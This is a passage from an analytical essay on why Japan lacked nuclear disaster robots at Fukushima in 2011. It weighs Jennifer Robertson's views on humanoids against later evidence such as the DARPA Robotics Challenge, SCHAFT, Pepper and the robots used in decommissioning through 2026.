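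While Cybernetics was building the Menhir robot for Japan, it used the same design for a second robot, the LMF, which it sold to Germany. Ten years later KHG still had the LMF in working order. The German robot survived because KHG had operators who trained on it.

The French machines were ready for an accident at home, but they did not help in Japan. *L'Action du Groupe INTRA suite à l'accident de Fukushima* (Mariotte and Chevallier, 2012) describes how INTRA moved more than 150 tonnes of equipment to an airport and chartered an Antonov cargo plane. On 19 March, with everything on the tarmac, the French government told the company that its machines would not be useful at Fukushima, and the plane left with other supplies. In April INTRA tried again with the nuclear company AREVA. It adapted a robot to sample contaminated water from pits up to 25 metres deep and trained five Japanese operators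 for two weeks, but TEPCO turned the offer down. A response company is built around its own country's plants, so perhaps we should not expect it to work as well abroad.

*Reuters Slams Japan for Lack of Nuclear Disaster Robots* (2011), posted a week after the earthquake by CRASAR, Robin Murphy's rescue-robot centre at Texas A&M University, calls the criticism of Japan "a bit unfair" because almost no country had robots for nuclear disasters and the United States was "in similar shape". This is right about the United States, which according to The Robot Report had 104 reactors and no robotic response group, while France had 58 reactors and a response group called INTRA. The PackBots were available because of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, not because of American nuclear planning. But France and Germany had prepared, which shows that a country with nuclear plants could do so at modest cost.

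Japan did have remotely operated construction machines ready, which engineers had developed after Mount Unzen erupted in 1991 to work in the path of its debris flows. Writing in 建設業界 (2013), a construction-industry magazine, Asama explains that the Ministry of Land, Infrastructure, Transport and Tourism deliberately kept using them at the volcano every year to preserve the technology. These machines were already clearing debris at Fukushima when the PackBots first went in. Asama argues that if nobody uses a technology, both the machines and the engineers disappear. He thinks it is hasty to blame roboticists for what was mostly a failure to organise the use of their robots.

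The Unzen machines had an easier job than a robot inside a reactor building, since they worked outdoors and did not have to climb stairs. But the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's experience also supports Asama. The agency had an older robot to rebuild, yet it still did not get a robot into unit 2 until 23 September 2011. One lesson Kawatsuma draws from the emergency, in *Nuclearized Robotics*, is that a specialised organisation has to train people on mock-ups.

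### Sending people instead

One remark in Nikkei's account of the 2001 verdict gives Robertson's argument considerable support. Behind the technical complaints, the newspaper saw a general opposition to robots, expressed in the statement that "it is quicker and easier to send personnel there while ensuring their safety". Robertson's essay discusses cheap workers and missing robots together without showing that anyone had chosen between them, but in this case the industry apparently did compare the two and preferred people.

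The remark only partly supports her argument. It mentions speed and convenience but not wages, and "personnel" could mean TEPCO's own technicians as easily as day labourers from a flophouse district. Nikkei does not name the speaker, and the newspaper itself judged that this attitude lay behind the decision. The assessors may also have been right about speed, at least for ordinary jobs. Asama (2012), in *原発事故対応のための遠隔操作機器の開発と運用*, an article on remotely operated equipment for nuclear accidents, concedes that such machines can do few tasks and are less efficient than people, but argues that putting efficiency and cost first increases workers' radiation exposure.

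The nuclear industry could pass radiation exposure on to its contract workers, which probably made it easier to abandon the robots. But the construction industry could hire labourers too, and it still used unmanned machines at Unzen. The danger there was sudden and obvious, so it was harder to ignore than a cancer that appears years after a job.

### Which explanations are compatible?

Most of these explanations fit together. Power companies that ruled out a severe accident had no reason to buy robots for one. Without a buyer, nobody maintained the machines or trained operators, and the use of contract workers meant that the companies lost little by this neglect. The evidence is strongest for the lack of a buyer and operator, because of Menhir's German twin and the machines at Unzen. The safety myth is the most likely reason for that lack. The popularity of humanoids explains the public's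 surprise better than it explains why no robots were ready.

Japan still had no organisation responsible for running disaster robots after the accident discredited the safety myth, which suggests that the myth was not the only reason it lacked one. Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan eyes deploying robots for highly irradiated environment* (2011) reports that the defence minister said on 31 May 2011 that he wanted to equip the Self-Defense Forces with robots. But Sanji Shinichiro of the Mitsubishi Research Institute predicted to Nikkei that new funding would fail as earlier funding had, because no organisation was responsible for running the robots. He looked at least partly right a year later, when Asama wrote in May 2012 that two new programmes, of 1 billion yen each, covered only the work at Fukushima and did not prepare for another accident, although the government and the power companies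 had begun to discuss a permanent base.

Other facts would help to separate the explanations. The assessors' full report might show whether they had weighed the robots against the cost of workers and workers' radiation doses. The power companies' budgets after 2001 would settle the claim about advertising, and a breakdown of robotics funding might show whether humanoids had taken money from rescue robots. It would also help to know whether French and German plants relied on temporary contract workers as heavily as Japan's did. If so, cheap labour can't explain why those countries kept robots and Japan did not.

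## How well has her judgement of Japanese humanoids held up since 2011?

In 2011 Robertson wrote one sentence about the fragility of humanoids. By 2020 she had written a book partly about the limits of Japanese robots and returned to the subject in interviews. Her fuller judgement fits the robots that work at Fukushima today, but it fits less well with the result of an American contest modelled on the accident, which a two-legged Japanese robot won in December 2013.

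### What she wrote and said later

In 2014 Robertson published an article comparing robot rights with human rights in Japan. Some roboticists and politicians wanted to give robots citizenship, although the state had a poor record on the rights of minorities whose families had lived in Japan for generations. She returned to the argument in her 2018 book. *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, a review by Shibe and Tebble for the Japan Society, cites her examples of Paro the seal and the cartoon robot Doraemon, and reports that such robots had received family registries and special residency permits, which Koreans born and raised in Japan could not get. This is close to her 2011 argument, because in both cases people admire robots while the state neglects a group of human beings, day labourers in the earlier work and minorities in the later.

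Robertson's book *Robo sapiens japanicus* also says much more about what robots can't do. She criticises press releases and publicity videos that make robots look as agile as those in science fiction. Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, quotes her remark that robots are "good to imagine and dream about, but more difficult to build". The last chapter, "Robot Reality Check", describes how little the real machines could do. Borthwick (2020), in another review, titled *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, finds the gap between publicity and reality clearest in the two places where Robertson describes her own encounters at length: trying on a robotic exoskeleton and visiting Wabot House, a prototype "Robot City". He complains that there are only two such passages, which is fair, since first-hand tests are the best way to counter a publicity video.

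Robertson told the anthropologist Daniel White, in an interview about her book, that robots are complex and expensive, so their makers depend on the state and large companies for money, and the robots come to embody those funders' priorities. Her main example in the book is Innovation 25, a 2007 government plan under Prime Minister Abe Shinzo, which pictured humanoids helping in family homes by 2025. She argues that the plan used new technology to promote an old-fashioned idea of the family, with women at home. Shibe and Tebble add that the plan neglected day-care centres, which would have helped women to take jobs.

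In the same interview, Robertson said that most robots for non-military consumers were "one-off prototypes" and that their makers heavily edited and sped up the videos. She exempted factory robots and perhaps the Roomba. She wanted roboticists to admit their failures and cited Jibo, an American household robot whose maker had raised nearly $4 million from the public but, she said, never delivered it. Jibo did reach buyers in 2017, though the company failed soon afterwards, so it is an example of a business failure rather than a robot that never left the laboratory.

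By October 2020 Robertson's judgement was a little more favourable. She told Huang that humanoids were "not very practical" and not very stable, but could lead to useful products. Engineers had used technology from Asimo, for instance, in devices that help people walk or support a nurse's back. She thought the really useful robots were bathtubs, toilets, rice cookers and vacuum cleaners.

Robertson kept her low opinion of humanoids as working machines and her suspicion that they draw attention away from people. She added an explanation, missing from her 2011 essay, of why the public expects too much of the robots, and she gave their makers credit for spin-offs.

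One remark from 2020 seems inconsistent with her earlier work. She told Huang that robots were probably taking jobs people did not want, because the jobs were dangerous and Japan's workforce was ageing. "There is no way to subject people to those kinds of employment," she said. But her essay on Fukushima had described an industry that subjected elderly day labourers to such work. She may have meant that this was wrong, but if she meant that it was impossible, her own evidence from 2011 contradicts her.

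### The DARPA Robotics Challenge

The American agency DARPA started its Robotics Challenge because its officials thought robots had missed an opportunity at Fukushima. Pratt, who ran the contest, explains that his staff asked emergency workers and other experts which abilities might have helped in the first days. The trials had eight tasks:

- drive a utility vehicle and get out of it
- walk across rough ground
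- clear debris from a doorway
- open a series of doors
- climb an industrial ladder
- cut through a wall with a power tool
- find and close leaking valves
- carry a fire hose and connect it

The tasks favoured a human shape, though DARPA did not require one. A robot had to work in places built for people and use their tools, so designers tended to give it limbs instead of wheels or tracks. Human operators supervised it from out of sight. DARPA varied the quality of the communication link because the link at Fukushima had been so poor. The robot thus needed enough autonomy to finish a small step such as turning a valve. Pratt allowed 30 minutes for each task and predicted robots with roughly the mobility and dexterity of a one-year-old child.

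Sixteen teams competed in Florida on 20 and 21 December 2013. SCHAFT, a small company from Tokyo, won with 27 points out of 32. According to DARPA (2013), the second-placed team, from a Florida research institute, scored 20. SCHAFT also did best at crossing rough ground, clearing debris, climbing the ladder and connecting the hose. Four teams got at least half the points, and Pratt had said he would be thrilled if even one did.

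This is the best evidence against a sweeping version of Robertson's judgement. People expected rough ground and ladders to defeat a robot like Asimo, but a two-legged Japanese robot handled both better than its rivals did. Asimo's fragility therefore reflects what Honda designed it to do, and doesn't show that every Japanese humanoid had to be fragile. But the trials were still a demonstration. The robots had power cables and safety lines, there was no radiation, and the teams knew the tasks in advance. Pratt put the cost of the robots at up to several million dollars each.

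Robertson met some potential entrants at a conference on humanoid robots in Osaka in late 2012, where several Asian roboticists said openly that they were reluctant to join the DARPA Robotics Challenge because of its military orientation. In 2014 she found it "perhaps ironic" that SCHAFT, a team of Japanese roboticists formerly associated with the University of Tokyo, had then come first. She also wrote that Google bought SCHAFT after this success, but Google had bought it beforehand. DARPA had helped pay for SCHAFT's entry in the trials. According to IEEE Spectrum's *SCHAFT Staying in DARPA Robotics Challenge, More Teams Joining DRC Finals*, DARPA announced after the trials that SCHAFT would stay in the contest but turn down further DARPA money. Some observers thought Google did not want ties to the American military.

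SCHAFT did not compete in the final in Pomona, California, in June 2015. DARPA had made the final harder by removing the power cables and safety lines. Robots had to drive a car, open a door, turn a valve, deal with rubble, climb stairs and complete a surprise task, which on the last day was to move an electrical plug from one socket to another. The South Korean team KAIST won the $2 million prize with eight points in 44 minutes and 28 seconds. Two American teams also scored eight but took longer. KAIST's humanoid, Hubo, could kneel and roll on wheels, so it avoided much of the walking.

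The highest-placed Japanese team, AIST-NEDO, came tenth with five points (Lewis, 2015). New Atlas reported that its robot, HRP2+, did very well until it reached the debris. The other three Japanese teams on the scoreboard got four, three and no points. This was a clear disappointment after 2013, but it isn't a good measure of how Japanese robotics had changed in eighteen months, because the strongest Japanese team did not compete.

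### SCHAFT, Asimo and Pepper

SCHAFT never turned its winning robot into a product. Its founders started the company in 2012 and turned to Google because they could not find investors in Japan, according to Nikkei's *Google parent to pull plug on bipedal robot development*. Google's parent company, Alphabet, later tried to sell SCHAFT to Japan's SoftBank, but the deal fell through and Alphabet closed SCHAFT in 2018. MIT Technology Review called SCHAFT's robot "extremely advanced" and suggested that Alphabet might be turning to more practical robots, such as ordinary robotic arms for manufacturing. Japan's rescue robots had also lacked a steady buyer, so this failure was not limited to humanoids. Robertson blames the state and large companies for the robots Japan gets, but in this case an American military agency and private investors made the most important decisions.

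Some of Asimo's technology did reach Fukushima. In June 2013 Honda and AIST, a national research institute, began using a survey robot on the ground floor of unit 2. It was an arm on a tracked platform that could raise its instruments to about seven metres to inspect places that other robots could not see. Honda had adapted the control of the arm's many joints from its work on Asimo. This is a better example of a spin-off than the ones Robertson gave in 2020, because it answers the question her colleagues had asked in 2011. The humanoid was unsuitable for the reactor building, but some of its engineering was useful there in a robot without legs.

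Honda also kept developing legged robots. In 2017 its engineers presented E2-DR, a prototype humanoid for disaster response that could climb ladders and stairs and squeeze through narrow gaps. So at least one Japanese company was trying to build the robot that the public had wanted in 2011, although emergency services could not order E2-DR. In June 2018 Honda announced that it was still developing two-legged robots but would no longer use the name Asimo (Meyer, 2018, *Honda’s Trailblazing ASIMO Robot Is Walking Off Into the Sunset*). Asimo continued to perform for visitors at a Tokyo science museum until March 2022.

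Pepper, SoftBank's talking humanoid on wheels, is a harder case for Robertson because SoftBank mass-produced it and sold it for 198,000 yen, or about $1,790. But SoftBank stopped making it in August 2020 after unsold robots piled up, according to Fortune (2021). Two months later Robertson told Huang that Pepper tended to "malfunction a lot". If she thought that Japanese companies could not manufacture a humanoid in quantity, she was wrong, but she was right to doubt that they had one that enough customers wanted to keep buying. Innovation 25 had also pictured humanoids as ordinary members of Japanese households by 2025, and that has not happened.

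### Fukushima in 2026

The robots now working at Fukushima Daiichi are mostly arms, cranes and drones. The clearest example of one doing routine work is a remotely operated crane at unit 2, which loads fuel assemblies one by one into a transport container inside the storage pool on the fifth floor. Jiji Press' *N-Fuel Removal from Fukushima No. 2 Reactor Pool Begins* (2026) puts radiation there at 3 to 5 millisieverts an hour. At 5 millisieverts an hour, a worker would reach Japan's ordinary annual limit of 50 millisieverts in ten hours.

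TEPCO began with 28 unused fuel assemblies, which are less dangerous, and then started on 587 spent ones. It had removed seven of the spent assemblies by mid-August 2026, according to The Japan Times' *Tepco begins removal of radioactive spent fuel from Fukushima No. 2 reactor* (2026). The company planned to pause in October to check the equipment and make room in another pool, and hopes to finish by the end of fiscal 2028.

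The melted fuel is much harder to reach, and its removal by robot is still at the trial stage. About 880 tonnes of debris remain in the three damaged reactors. In *A telescoping robot retrieves fuel debris*, Marcus (2026) describes the device that brought out a piece about the size of a grain of rice from unit 2 in November 2024. TEPCO took a second sample in April 2025. Together they weigh about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total.

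On 2 October 2026 TEPCO put a robotic arm, developed jointly by Japanese and British engineers, into the same reactor. The arm is 22 metres long, according to Jin (2026) in *На аварийной «Фукусиме-1» в реактор запустили 22-метровую роботизированную «руку»*. It will first clear its path by cutting rails and cables with water jets, while cameras record the inside of the containment vessel, the sealed structure around the reactor. Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026) reports that this should take about half a year and that TEPCO then hopes to collect several grams of debris in 2027.

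TEPCO made 21 flights with very small drones inside unit 3's containment vessel in March 2026, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). Engineers used the pictures to build a three-dimensional model and found a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the reactor's steel pressure vessel, which is 14 centimetres thick. Melted fuel had probably burned through it. Xinhua's *日本福岛核事故反应堆压力容器底部存在约3米大洞* (2026) reports that TEPCO expects to begin removing debris from unit 3 on a large scale in fiscal 2037 at the earliest, 26 years after the accident.

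None of these machines has a human shape, and it is hard to see what a human shape would add. The arm has to reach through an opening in the containment vessel and the drones have to fly around inside one, and legs would help with neither task. The case for legs and hands was always stronger for the corridors and staircases of the first weeks, which DARPA had in mind.

The next generation of robots may be more autonomous. Kim (2026) reports in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입* that in August 2026 the Japanese government and TEPCO were planning a consortium with universities, manufacturers and start-ups to bring in AI-controlled robots. The industry ministry intended to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. That is more than a hundred times what Japan spent on its accident robots in 2000, although the budget may cover much besides Fukushima. Kim lists as candidates drones to survey buildings,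 robots to gather data and arms to cut and remove pipes.

Elsewhere, humanoids have begun to be used commercially. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, started carrying plastic bins in a Georgia warehouse under a commercial contract in 2024. "Not very practical" is therefore now too strong as a general verdict on humanoids. But a warehouse has a flat, dry floor, and a person can walk over to a robot that has stopped, so Digit's job is little evidence of whether a humanoid could manage a flooded stairwell that nobody can enter.

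### Judging robots by what people feel

In *Affective Technology in Times of Crisis*, an essay for the tenth anniversary of the disaster, the anthropologist Nishimura recalls that the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* ran the headline "Useless Japanese Robots" on 20 April 2011. She asks what it means to invest in "the dream of robotics" if the machines turn out to be useless, and answers that they were useful in the next crisis, the coronavirus pandemic. The industry ministry published 29 examples of robots that were helping, including one that greeted patients at a treatment centre and told them everyone was rooting for them. Robertson also praised pandemic robots in 2020, but her examples disinfected rooms or delivered food, whereas Nishimura counts company and encouragement as useful work too.

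White, who had interviewed Robertson, takes this approach further with his colleague Hirofumi Katsuno. In Anthropology News he writes that they ask how attempts to model emotion in machines are changing people's emotional lives. In *Haptic Creatures*, Katsuno and White (2022) accept Robertson's point that companion robots can do little, citing her last chapter, but study what people get from them anyway. They write about companionship rather than disaster response, but robots of the same kind were also taken to the evacuation shelters in 2011.

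Their main example is Qoobo, a furry, headless cushion with a tail that wags when someone strokes it. Katsuno showed it to 20 people at his university in June 2019, and three of them took one home. One student kept hers for about three months. She decided that it could not replace a pet, partly because it never came to her, but when she lost a video game she found herself reaching for it, and it comforted her.

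This is thin evidence about disasters. Katsuno and White concentrate on two students, whom they chose partly because their accounts were "particularly evocative", and losing a video game is not comparable to losing a home. They also report that people in the industry speak of a "three-month barrier", after which owners lose interest, which supports Robertson's doubts about these robots as products. Still, their study suggests a weakness in her 2011 essay, which dismissed Asimo and Paro in the shelters as offering a few hours of distraction. Someone who has spent months behind a cardboard partition in a shelter might value that distraction quite highly. Robertson later spoke better of Paro, and in 2020 she called it the leading therapeutic robot in the world.

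Borthwick thinks that her book treats robots as little more than products of their makers' prejudices, which leaves out how people actually live with them. Katsuno and White supply some of what he finds missing. Shibe and Tebble object that she pays too much attention to the government and too little to other groups, and that she generalises about "the Japanese". She does generalise in the 2020 interview, where she told Huang that "the Japanese" are not afraid of robots taking their jobs. Gray (2026), however, credits her with challenging the assumption that Japan is naturally "robot-loving". In March 2011, seven years before her book appeared, some Japanese roboticists complained that their profession spent too much effort on humanoids. Their complaints would have been good evidence for her challenge.
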